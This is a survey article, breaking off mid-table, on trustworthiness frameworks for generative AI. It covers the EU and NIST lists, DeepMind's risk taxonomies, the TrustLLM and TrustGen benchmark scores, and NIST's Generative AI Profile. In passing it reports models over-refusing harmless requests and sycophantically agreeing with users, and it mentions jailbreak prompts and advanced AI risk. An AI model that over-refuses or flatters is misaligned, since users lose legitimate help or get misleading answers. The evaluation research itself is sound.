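# Trustworthiness frameworks for generative AI: how they classify risk and how transport, healthcare and finance have adapted them

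## What a trustworthiness framework is and how it sorts risks

A trustworthiness framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document that sets out what to examine before relying on an AI system, often with advice on handling the problems it covers. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have written many. The more recent ones mostly concern generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video rather than only analysing existing data. Some frameworks apply to any use of the technology, while others adapt a general framework to one industry, such as transport, healthcare or finance.

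### The basic terms

Trustworthiness is the degree to which relying on a system for a given use is justified. For example, people may be justified in relying on a transit agency's chatbot for bus times but not for advice on travelling with medication. Under the technical standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, a system must also do what its stakeholders expect, and someone must be able to check that it does.

*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues) treats trust as a psychological state of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the system. It points out that people can trust a system that is not trustworthy and distrust one that is. Passengers may trust a chatbot after a week of correct answers, even if it gets every holiday timetable wrong. They may also ignore a chatbot that is nearly always right, because they cannot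 tell that it is.

A dimension is a property on which people judge trustworthiness, such as privacy or fairness. A chatbot that gives useful answers in English but useless ones in Czech does badly on fairness. Harm is actual damage to people, property, institutions or the environment, such as when a wrong departure time leaves a passenger stranded at midnight. A risk is a possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, usually in levels from broad to narrow. For example, "misinformation" might contain "bad medical advice", which might contain "wrong dosages".

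A benchmark is a fixed or regularly renewed set of tests used to score models. For example, a model might be scored on the share of 500 timetable questions it answers correctly. Deciding whether a long reply is misleading or insulting is harder than counting correct departure times, so many developers use a judge model to score the replies. A judge model is itself a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, note that developers usually calibrate automated scoring against human raters. The raters have biases of their own, since they seldom resemble the wider population.

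### Sorting by property, by harm and by cause

Suppose a passenger asks a transit agency's chatbot who drives the number 12 bus, and the chatbot replies with the driver's name and home address. There are three common ways to classify what happened.

One way to sort risks is by the system property that failed, which here is privacy. If the passenger had used a trick to get past the chatbot's safeguards, security would have failed as well. This method suits engineers because they can specify and test properties before anyone gets hurt.

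Sorting by harm starts from the driver. Publishing a person's address can lead to harassment, fear or the cost of moving house, and it may do so whether or not the system met its specification. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, keep the system and its surroundings apart. They list seven categories to evaluate in a system with no particular use yet:

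- bias, including stereotypes and demeaning portrayals of groups
- cultural values, and content that some cultures find sensitive
- worse performance for some groups than for others
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- the money the system costs
- its carbon emissions and other costs to the environment
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

Five further categories concern society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. The leak belongs in the first list, and its consequences for the driver belong in the second. This scheme uses "trustworthiness" for only part of one category, while most frameworks use the word for everything they cover.

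The third approach classifies a risk by who or what caused it, and when. If somebody posted a staff list online, and the developer collected it and the model memorised it, the cause lies in the training data, long before the agency bought the chatbot. Alternatively, the model may have inferred the address from other clues without ever seeing it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, use a very similar invented dialogue and stress that leaks and inferences look alike to the victim but have entirely different root causes. To prevent leaks, developers can redact the training data or use differential privacy, a family of methods that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. Neither helps much against inference, where the remedy may be to stop the application from making certain kinds of guess. Weidinger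 and colleagues add that a fix further downstream, such as an output filter, can be more practical than one at the origin.

### The two lists that later frameworks build on

Two official lists, one European and one American, recur throughout the later literature. Both sort mainly by property.

The older is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set seven requirements:

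- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance, which includes the quality of data and legitimate access to them
- transparency: traceable decisions, explanations suited to the audience, and notice that one is dealing with an AI system
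- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being, with future generations and other living beings in view
- accountability: audits, and redress for those affected

After a trial with outside organisations in 2019, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist, which it issued in July 2020.

The American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and specific to no sector. The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven characteristics, several with definitions from international standards:

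- valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attack, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it
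- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached a decision, and why, in the sense of what the output means in context
- privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facts about themselves
- fair, with harmful bias managed, whether the bias comes from institutions, from data and computation or from human thinking

NIST's list has a structure that the European list lacks. Validity and reliability are necessary for the other characteristics, while accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy can lower accuracy, which may in turn affect fairness. In NIST's view, analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting.

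According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency is revising the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the seven headings names these subjects, but the text under fairness, which refers to equality and equity, looks the most likely to change.

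### What generative models changed

Both lists cover AI in general. An older system might sort loan applications into "accept" and "refuse", and an auditor could examine how often it made each kind of mistake and for which applicants. A language model instead assigns a probability p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) to sequences of words or word fragments, and software draws text from that distribution piece by piece. The model has far too many possible outputs to list, and the same question can produce different answers.

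One model also serves many purposes, so a rating of the model alone cannot show how its risks vary with use. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false statements, which pose a high risk when a user wants political information and perhaps a low one in creative writing.

Generative models can reproduce training data they have memorised, a privacy problem that the older loan-sorting system did not have in this form because it never produced text. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 0.1% of the samples drawn from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were text copied word for word from its training data. Some of it identified individuals. Weidinger and colleagues also describe Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers and led to a class-action lawsuit. Memorisation can also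 inflate benchmark scores. One question-answering model's score fell from 44.7 to 22.0 when researchers removed the test questions that it could answer by copying from its training set.

Another risk is hallucination, fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, trace it to the training objective, because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. They argue that even training only on true sentences would not guarantee true output, because "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have almost the same form. Their argument concerns models that learn from text alone. The paper also mentions systems that look up sources before answering, and reports improved factual performance for one of them.

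Language models also made misuse easy. Someone who once needed time and some skill to write a convincing fake news story or a personalised scam can now ask a model for one. A college student made international headlines by using GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to write compelling fake news.

### The DeepMind taxonomies

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the first influential attempt to classify these risks. Laura Weidinger and colleagues began the work in autumn 2020, gathering risks in workshops among themselves and then searching the literature for any they had missed. They published a long report in December 2021 and a shorter conference version in 2022, both containing 21 risks in six areas. In 2023, Weidinger and a partly different team published a revision that extended the categories to images, audio and video. The table compares the areas in the three versions, which match closely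 in most rows but only loosely in the fifth.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity harms |
| Information hazards | Information hazards | Information and safety harms |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms |
| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious use |
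| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |

An information hazard is a risk from true information, such as the driver's address. The fifth area originally covered only dialogue systems. Users who think of a chatbot as something like a person may rely on it too much or confide in it. By 2023 the area had grown to include deepfakes made without consent and the use of artists' work without permission.

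The areas are not all defined on the same basis. Most describe a kind of harm, but "malicious uses" describes a cause, the user's intention, and the original fifth area describes a type of product. The same false article about an election therefore counts as misinformation if the user wanted the truth and as malicious use if the user wanted a forgery. The 2021 report does not always apply this distinction. Its invented example of a model inferring a politician's private life appears under information hazards, even though the user intends blackmail or stalking. Later compilers' counts of risks per category depend on these classification decisions.

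Perhaps more usefully, Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models and "anticipated" if there was not. They expected anticipated risks to become observed ones, and some soon did. Fraud, for example, was an anticipated risk in 2022, but a year later Weidinger and colleagues could cite real cases of scammers imitating a familiar voice.

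The early versions deliberately left out harms from training (such as the working conditions of people who label data), risks of particular applications, models that handle images, and dangers that depend on much more advanced AI. The 2023 paper filled some of these gaps and added a three-layer scheme for measurement. If a model gives wrong bus times, for example, researchers at the capability layer measure how often it does so. At the human interaction layer, they study whether passengers believe the answer or check it, and at the systemic layer, whether people stop trusting official timetables. Of the existing evaluations the team collected up to October 2023, most were at the capability layer and three quarters tested text. Four tested audio and none tested video.

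The taxonomy spread widely. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many published lists, took its starting categories from the 2022 version, partly because that version and its companion papers were among the most cited in the review. *Risk Cards* raises the main objection, which is that such taxonomies are invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing any one deployment. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded application-specific risks from the start, so the objection applies more to organisations that use the taxonomy as a checklist than to the taxonomy itself.

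### Why similar lists can be different products

A survey of papers, an official framework and a benchmark may all list "privacy" and "fairness". A survey's categories reflect what researchers have written about, so a heavily studied risk can fill several of them without being common or serious. An official framework sets out what organisations should attend to and who should do it. Its headings come from consultation and sometimes from politics, as NIST's revision shows.

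A benchmark needs inputs and a metric, so it can cover only what somebody has found a way to measure. People still have to decide what score is good enough for a particular use. Some headings in a framework are hard to benchmark. Accountability, for example, depends partly on how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles complaints, which can't be tested with prompts. A framework can also be about testing without being a benchmark. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a NIST draft of August 2026 offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

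Authors nonetheless merge these lists freely. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the European requirements, NIST's characteristics, the dimensions of the TrustLLM benchmark and other sources into eight groups. It puts truthfulness, which TrustLLM tests, in the same group as validity, which NIST defines by the requirements of a specific intended use. But a model could do very well on general factual questions and still fail to give the transit agency's passengers the correct timetable for this Sunday.

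## TrustLLM and TrustGen: dimensions turned into test scores

TrustLLM and TrustGen are benchmarks that score generative models on several dimensions of trustworthiness. Yue Huang is the first author of both. TrustLLM, from January 2024, covers only language models, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. TrustGen, from 2025, also covers models that produce or read images, and it includes software for replacing the test questions.

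### TrustLLM and its six tested dimensions

*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) draws on a broad review of the literature to set out principles for eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Machine ethics here means a model's ability to make acceptable moral judgements, for example about whether to keep a lost wallet.

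TrustLLM tested only the first six dimensions because, according to its project site, transparency and accountability are difficult to benchmark. As a result, its scores don't reflect how openly and thoroughly a developer documents its model.

For the other six dimensions, TrustLLM tested 16 well-known models on more than 30 datasets. Models that were more useful in general also tended to be more trustworthy. Proprietary models mostly did better than open-source ones, which anyone can download and run, though a few open-source models came very close. Some models refused harmless requests because they mistook them for harmful ones.

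The link between usefulness and trustworthiness may come partly from the choice of tests. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of the field, reports that the more trustworthy models excelled at tasks such as categorising stereotypes and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). A model needs a good command of language to recognise a stereotype, so a fairness test built on that task also measures general ability.

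### Much the same literature under different headings

Five months before TrustLLM appeared, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, surveyed much the same literature and arrived at different headings. They thought that practitioners lacked clear guidance on how to check whether a model's outputs agree with social norms, values and regulations. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists its seven categories and 29 subcategories:

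- reliability: misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration (misplaced confidence) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)
- safety: violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues and privacy violation
- fairness: injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias and unequal performance across groups
- resistance to misuse: propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering and leaks of copyrighted content
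- explainability and reasoning: lack of interpretability, and limited logical and causal reasoning
- social norms: toxicity, unawareness of emotions and cultural insensitivity
- robustness: prompt attacks, changes in the kind of data the model meets, the effects of interventions, and poisoned training data

Liu and colleagues measured eight of the 29 subcategories on several widely used models. They found that models with more alignment, meaning more work by the developer to make them behave as people intend, tended to do better overall, though how much it helped varied by category.

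Privacy is one of TrustLLM's main dimensions, but Liu and colleagues list it as one of six concerns under safety. This affects how much privacy would count in an overall score. In an equal average of TrustLLM's six tested dimensions, it would count for one sixth. Averaging Liu and colleagues' subcategories within each category, and then averaging the seven categories, would reduce its share to 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42. A model that leaks bus drivers' addresses would therefore lose seven times as many points under the first scheme, even if both used the same privacy questions.

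### TrustGen's eight guidelines

For TrustGen, the team looked beyond research papers. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, assembled people from ten fields, including law, medicine, robotics and computer security. They reviewed the EU's AI Act, the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the safety practices of 14 companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Adobe. After several rounds of discussion they drafted a set of guidelines, and a panel of experts and stakeholders voted on the drafts and ranked them. In describing the vote, they don't say how many people took part or how close it was. The final eight are:

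1. The model is fair, respects moral principles and differences between users, and avoids offensive content.
2. Developers tell users what the model is for and where its limits lie, and are open about information that bears on trustworthiness.
3. People oversee every stage, from design to deployment.
4. Developers and organisations are identifiable and answer for the model's behaviour, with audits to enforce this.
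5. The model withstands attacks and copes with rare or unusual inputs.
6. The model is as helpful as it can be without harming people or their physical, digital or reputational assets.
7. The model gives accurate information and tells the user when it is uncertain.
8. The model protects both the information users provide and the information it generates about them.

Some of these guidelines need interpretation before anyone can apply them. For guideline 6, Huang and colleagues borrow a pair of questions from OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. In the other, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should help only the shopkeeper, although a useful answer to either question would contain much of the same information. The model has to rely on the user's stated purpose, which may be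 false.

Guideline 3 allows indirect oversight. In some training methods, people label the model's answers, while in others a second model, trained on human judgements or written principles, does most of the judging. Huang and colleagues accept both as long as people can audit the system and remain accountable for it.

The argument for guideline 2 is less convincing. Huang and colleagues argue that developers need not publish a model's architecture or the details of its training data, and they cite the AI Act's article on confidentiality. But the passage they quote requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and has little bearing on what developers must disclose to the public.

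The team intends the guidelines as a fixed set of values, while each developer chooses metrics and thresholds to suit its product. A transit agency and a games studio could therefore both follow guideline 7 but accept very different error rates.

### From guidelines to tested dimensions

A table in the preprint relates the eight guidelines to nine dimensions: TrustLLM's eight plus "advanced AI risk", which covers autonomous systems that might pursue goals in conflict with human well-being. The review of laws and company policies changed the list of dimensions very little. This seems to be because the team started with dimensions it knew how to test and related the guidelines to them afterwards, although the original eight may already have covered what lawmakers and companies care about. However, TrustGen has no dimension for environmental well-being, which is part of one of the European Commission's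 seven requirements.

Huang and colleagues test seven of the nine dimensions, again leaving out transparency and accountability, so no score measures compliance with guidelines 2 and 4. Guideline 3 has a similar problem, because human oversight depends on how an organisation runs its projects.

Only language models get all seven tests. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, get all but advanced AI risk. Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, get all but machine ethics and advanced AI risk.

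The meaning of a dimension can also change with the type of model. Truthfulness covers hallucination, sycophancy and honesty in language models, but for text-to-image models it means that the picture matches the request. The team's software combines objects, attributes and relations into a description, such as "a yellow bus beside a wooden shelter", and the model generates a picture from it. A vision-language model then answers yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether there is a bus, whether it is yellow and whether it is beside the shelter. The score is the share of "yes" answers. A model can therefore score well by generating a photorealistic image of an event that never happened, as long as the user asked for it.

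### How TrustGen renews its questions

Fixed benchmarks go out of date, and models can memorise them. TrustGen uses three modules to produce new questions.

The Metadata Curator gathers raw material by reformatting existing datasets, using a web-browsing program powered by a language model to find current information, or having a model generate new data. Huang and colleagues don't let a model they will evaluate write complete test cases.

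The Test Case Builder turns the material into questions with known answers. In the preprint's example, a language model rewrites the social norm that it is uncivilised to spit in public as "Is spitting in public considered good behavior?" The correct answer, "No", comes from the original norm. The language model changes only the wording, which reduces the risk that the test will favour the model's own opinions. For other tests, the module applies fixed rules, such as adding noise to a text or an image to test robustness.

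The Contextual Variator changes the form of a question, since models can respond differently to different wordings. It can paraphrase the question, change its length, or convert its format, so the question about spitting might become multiple-choice or open-ended. People then check that each item has kept its meaning and still tests what it should.

Some dimensions have newer questions than others. For four of the preprint's 13 language-model subdimensions (stereotypes, robustness, machine ethics and advanced AI risk), the raw material comes only from existing datasets. A model that has memorised such a dataset may still recognise an item after it has been reworded. Web-browsing protects better against this, and the team uses it for subdimensions including privacy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards).

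Fresh questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. If two models are tested six months apart, one may score higher only because its questions were easier, so a fair comparison requires running both on the same batch. Other researchers can do this themselves with the team's open-source toolkit, which *TRUSTEVAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### Scores for three types of model

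The preprint reports results for 37 models, and the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports results for 39. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, gives the breakdown by type. The averages in this table come from the preprint and are out of 100.

| Type | Models, 2025 | Models, 2026 | Tested dimensions | Highest average | Lowest average |
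|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 8 | 8 | 5 | CogView-3-Plus, 74.96 | HunyuanDiT, 68.84 |
| Language | 19 | 21 | 7 | o1-mini, 82.75 | Claude 3 Haiku, 74.93 |
| Vision-language | 10 | 10 | 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 75.46 | Llama 3.2 90B Vision, 47.33 |

The models in the preprint are old by now, and none of the dated versions is later than September 2024. The scores are still useful for studying the method, but not for judging the models people use today.

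Truthfulness was by far the weakest dimension for the text-to-image models. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored highest at 44.80, and the other seven scored between 28 and 36. Human annotators found the pictures attractive and consistent in style. But in scenes with several objects, the models often put the objects side by side without the relation the prompt described, or drew the main object and neglected the rest. Robustness scores barely differed, ranging from 92.98 to 94.77 across the eight models.

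The language models also scored lowest on truthfulness overall, between 58.54 and 68.18. On safety they scored between 82.62 and 96.14, but Huang and colleagues chose practical attacks that need few resources and avoided most of those that require access to a model's inner workings. The safety score therefore measures how well a model resists an ordinary user with a copied jailbreak prompt, and a determined attacker might get much further.

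Safety scores also depend on what counts as a successful attack. If a jailbroken model gives a wrong recipe for a poison, the developer would say the model failed because it should have refused, while the attacker would say the attack failed because the recipe is useless. TrustGen's *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundational Models* argues for the developer's view. That seems right for a test of trustworthiness, since a model that complies but gets the chemistry wrong may get it right after the next upgrade.

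The vision-language models varied most. GLM-4V-Plus scored 43.00 on safety, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.90. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest fairness score of the ten (92.96) and the lowest privacy score (44.52). Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision had a low average mostly because it scored 12.60 on fairness and 1.96 on ethics. The smaller version scored 82.89 on ethics. The 1.96 may reflect refusals or answers in the wrong format rather than poor moral judgement, so it would be worth reading the model's answers before drawing conclusions from that score.

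Both versions of TrustGen find that open-source models now rival proprietary ones and sometimes beat them, unlike in TrustLLM. In the preprint, CogView-3-Plus beats DALL-E 3 on average, and Llama 3.1 70B comes within a quarter of a point of GPT-4o. The 2026 version identifies hallucination, fairness and privacy as the main remaining weaknesses.

The TrustGen preprint also concludes that the gap between leading models is narrowing, but the evidence for this is weaker. It compares its results with TrustLLM's, although the two benchmarks use different questions and models. It reports that most differences are below 10 points. This is true of the average scores for language and text-to-image models, but the averages for vision-language models span 28 points.

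### What goes into an average

To calculate a trustworthiness score, Huang and colleagues first make every result point the same way, so that higher is better. If a model produces toxic text in a proportion x of cases, for instance, its result is 1 − x. They convert everything to a scale from 0 to 100. Then they average the tasks within each subdimension, the subdimensions within each dimension, and finally the dimensions. For GPT-4o, the final step is:

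(64.01 + 93.65 + 80.28 + 80.28 + 99.04 + 78.46 + 82.77) / 7 = 82.64

Each dimension counts for one seventh. The table shows the preprint's scores for GPT-4o and four other language models.

| Dimension | o1-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 65.51 | 64.83 | 64.01 | 65.96 | 59.70 |
| Safety | 96.14 | 94.83 | 93.65 | 91.89 | 94.38 |
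| Fairness | 78.94 | 81.65 | 80.28 | 79.44 | 81.16 |
| Privacy | 90.59 | 81.65 | 80.28 | 79.44 | 81.16 |
| Robustness | 93.00 | 95.51 | 99.04 | 96.79 | 99.36 |
| Ethics | 69.49 | 73.65 | 78.46 | 80.07 | 78.46 |
| Advanced AI risk | 85.59 | 86.61 | 82.77 | 83.26 | 55.70 |
| Average | 82.75 | 82.68 | 82.64 | 82.41 | 78.56 |

In the preprint, 16 of the 19 language models, including GPT-4o, each scored the same for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. Two unrelated sets of tests would almost never produce that, so this looks like a copying error. The exceptions are o1-preview, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, all reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These three also have whole-number robustness scores, unlike the other 16, so the team may have tested them separately and entered their results differently.

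The duplicated figures are included in the averages, and the leading models are close enough for this to affect their order. GPT-4o would overtake o1-mini if its true privacy score were just one point higher. If the privacy column is faulty, the safest course is to leave it out, which puts GPT-4o first with 83.0 and moves o1-mini from first to sixth with 81.4. If the fairness column is faulty instead, leaving it out keeps o1-mini first with 83.4. The preprint's ranking therefore can't show which of the leading language models is most trustworthy.

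Even if the figures were correct, the equal weights would still be a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet trails GPT-4o by about four points, but the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point without the score for advanced AI risk. Whether Claude was the less trustworthy model depends on how much this dimension matters for the task, and it probably matters very little for a chatbot that only answers questions about bus times.

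The ranking of the two leading text-to-image models also depends on how the scores are weighted. DALL-E 3 scores higher than CogView-3-Plus on truthfulness and 23 points higher on safety, but CogView-3-Plus has the higher average because it does better on fairness and privacy. If safety counts double, DALL-E 3 leads by 76.1 to 74.3. A publisher of children's books might weight the scores that way, while a company that makes pictures of real customers might care more about privacy.

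The weights below the level of dimensions are uneven too. Safety for language models has three subdimensions, so each counts for 1/21 of the overall score, while robustness has none and its result counts for a full 1/7. Coping with typing errors therefore counts three times as much as resisting jailbreaks. This difference results from how the team divided up the tests, not from a decision about which matters more.

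Averages in other benchmarks hide weak results in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 on five safety tests. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84. It scored 0.92 or higher on four of the tests but only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The average suggests a fairly safe model with room for improvement, but Grok-4 did badly on the test most directly related to misuse.

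One remedy is to publish a separate score for each dimension, as Huang and colleagues also do, and to set a minimum for each one that matters. A transit agency could reject any model that scores below 95 for privacy, however well it scores on ethics. The agency would choose its own thresholds, though it would have to justify them.

### Scores belong to one version of a model

Developers update their models often, and a trust score may not hold for the next version. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that model cards, the fact sheets developers publish with their models, list trust scores without the dates they were measured. Developers also routinely carry the same score over to later versions.

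In *The Moving Target*, Fan and colleagues tested three successive generations of four families of open-source chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five trust benchmarks with three prompt wordings each, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 answers. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would explain. This result held when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model family, and when they scored the answers more strictly.

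The measure is the average size of the change, whether up or down. An old score is therefore a poor guide to a new version, but this doesn't mean that newer models are less trustworthy. An organisation that approved a chatbot based on its benchmark results would have to repeat the tests after each update.

### Refusals and links between dimensions

A model can avoid harmful output by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. For example, it might lecture a passenger about violence when asked how to kill time at the station. TrustLLM reported this problem, often called over-refusal, in 2024, and the TrustGen preprint found it again in some language models.

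TrustGen counts over-refusal against a model's safety score under the name "exaggerated safety", but the penalty is limited. A model that refused everything would score about 100 for resisting jailbreaks, 100 for avoiding toxicity and 0 for exaggerated safety. Its overall safety score would be 67, higher than those of five of the eight text-to-image models. Such a model would be useless to the transit agency, and its scores on other dimensions would also be lower.

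More recent models seem to have largely overcome over-refusal, at least on one test, XSTest. In the Future of Life Institute's figures from November 2025, all six models with results scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on it. The same six ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench. Developers may have tuned their models to questions like XSTest's, which have been public for years. Still, GPT-5's scores of 0.97 on XSTest and 0.98 on HarmBench suggest that a model can refuse few harmless requests without complying with harmful ones.

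Training that improves one dimension can damage another. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The training did not reliably make models more trustworthy, and often made them less so.

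Li and colleagues' result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that more aligned models did better overall. But Liu and colleagues compared widely used models, which also differ in size, in data and in many other ways. Li and colleagues looked at the effect of training on general preference data, so their study is the better guide to what that training does by itself. Their result is also plausible because people tend to like confident, agreeable answers, and a model trained on those preferences may learn to agree with a passenger who has the wrong timetable.

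The right balance depends on the use. The TrustGen website contrasts schools, where a model should strictly exclude harmful content, with medicine and research, where people may need graphic material. The same refusal would count in a model's favour in the first setting and against it in the second. Human reviewers can take the setting into account, but a benchmark with a single answer key scores the refusal the same way in both.

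### Reasoning models and other newer types

Researchers have applied much the same dimensions to newer types of model. TrustGen tests reasoning models on all seven dimensions. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview had the two highest safety scores of the 19 language models and the two lowest ethics scores. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, did not follow this pattern, so OpenAI's training may be the cause rather than step-by-step reasoning. Later studies focus on reasoning models specifically, including *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which cites TrustLLM.

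Benchmarks for images and for particular industries tend to cover fewer dimensions. According to the comparison tables in the TrustGen preprint, HEIM, a benchmark for text-to-image models, covers truthfulness, safety, fairness and robustness but not privacy. MultiTrust, for vision-language models, and AutoTrust, for driving, add privacy but leave out machine ethics and advanced AI risk.

In the preprint, Huang and colleagues discuss audio models, video models and agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but they give no scores for any of them. A transit agency that wanted a model to speak its platform announcements could look up how truthful and robust the model was in text, but it would need other tests to find out whether the model pronounced station names correctly or understood passengers over train noise.

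## NIST's Generative AI Profile: twelve risks and a set of actions

NIST, the American standards agency, published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024 as a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. It describes twelve risks and suggests 212 actions to address them. Unlike TrustLLM and TrustGen, it contains no tests or scores. Many of the actions cover matters those benchmarks leave out, such as who oversees a system and what an organisation does after something goes wrong.

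### Who wrote it and why

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, shares its main title with its parent document. Autio, Schwartz and six colleagues, all NIST staff or guest researchers, wrote the profile. President Biden had directed NIST to produce a generative AI companion to the framework in Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile on its website.

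A profile applies the general framework to a particular setting, use or technology. The Generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral", meaning it deals with something many industries have in common, so a hospital, a bank and a transit agency would all work from the same text. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

NIST drew on a public working group that considered only four topics: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracking where content came from and how people have altered it). The suggested actions mainly address those topics, so they cover some risks much more than others. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses. About a third of the 212 actions are labeled for information integrity, the risk closest to provenance, while only four are labeled for environmental impacts.

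### The four functions

The framework divides the work of managing risk into four functions, and the profile has a set of actions for each:

- **Govern** (58 actions) covers policies, responsibilities and the safety culture of the organisation. A transit agency would decide here who may switch its chatbot off.
- **Map** (39 actions) covers the system's purpose, its users and its possible effects. The agency would note that tourists will use the chatbot as well as commuters.
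- **Measure** (72 actions) covers testing and other ways of assessing the risks.
- **Manage** (43 actions) covers the response, including monitoring, repairs and shutting the system down.

NIST says Govern applies to every stage of risk management, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to one system at a particular stage of its life.

Each function has numbered subcategories that describe a result to aim for, and the profile lists its actions under 49 of them. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, the subcategory about showing that a system is valid and reliable. Below each group of actions, NIST names the kinds of work the actions concern, such as development, procurement or oversight.

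No organisation needs to carry out all 212 actions. An agency that buys a finished chatbot cannot remove personal data from the training set, as a developer could, but it can demand contract terms that let it examine the supplier's processes. NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own actions, which takes some skill. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) warned that the actions may require experience in organisational governance, system design and testing. A small transit agency may have no staff with this experience.

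### The twelve risks

The table follows NIST's order. The definitions are shortened, and the last column shows what sort of thing each heading names.

| Risk | Definition | What the heading names |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | People can more easily obtain information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials. | Content |
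| Confabulation | The system confidently produces false content that may mislead users. | A property of the model |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | People can more easily produce or come across threats, incitement, hateful material, and advice on self-harm or crime. | Content |
| Data privacy | Someone leaks, discloses or uses personal data without permission, or works out whom anonymous data describe. | Something to protect |
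| Environmental impacts | Training and running models takes a great deal of computing power, which may harm ecosystems. | Something to protect |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | The system amplifies existing biases, works less well for some groups or languages, or produces outputs that are too alike. | A property of the model |
| Human-AI configuration | Users treat the system as human, rely on it too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it. | How people use the system |
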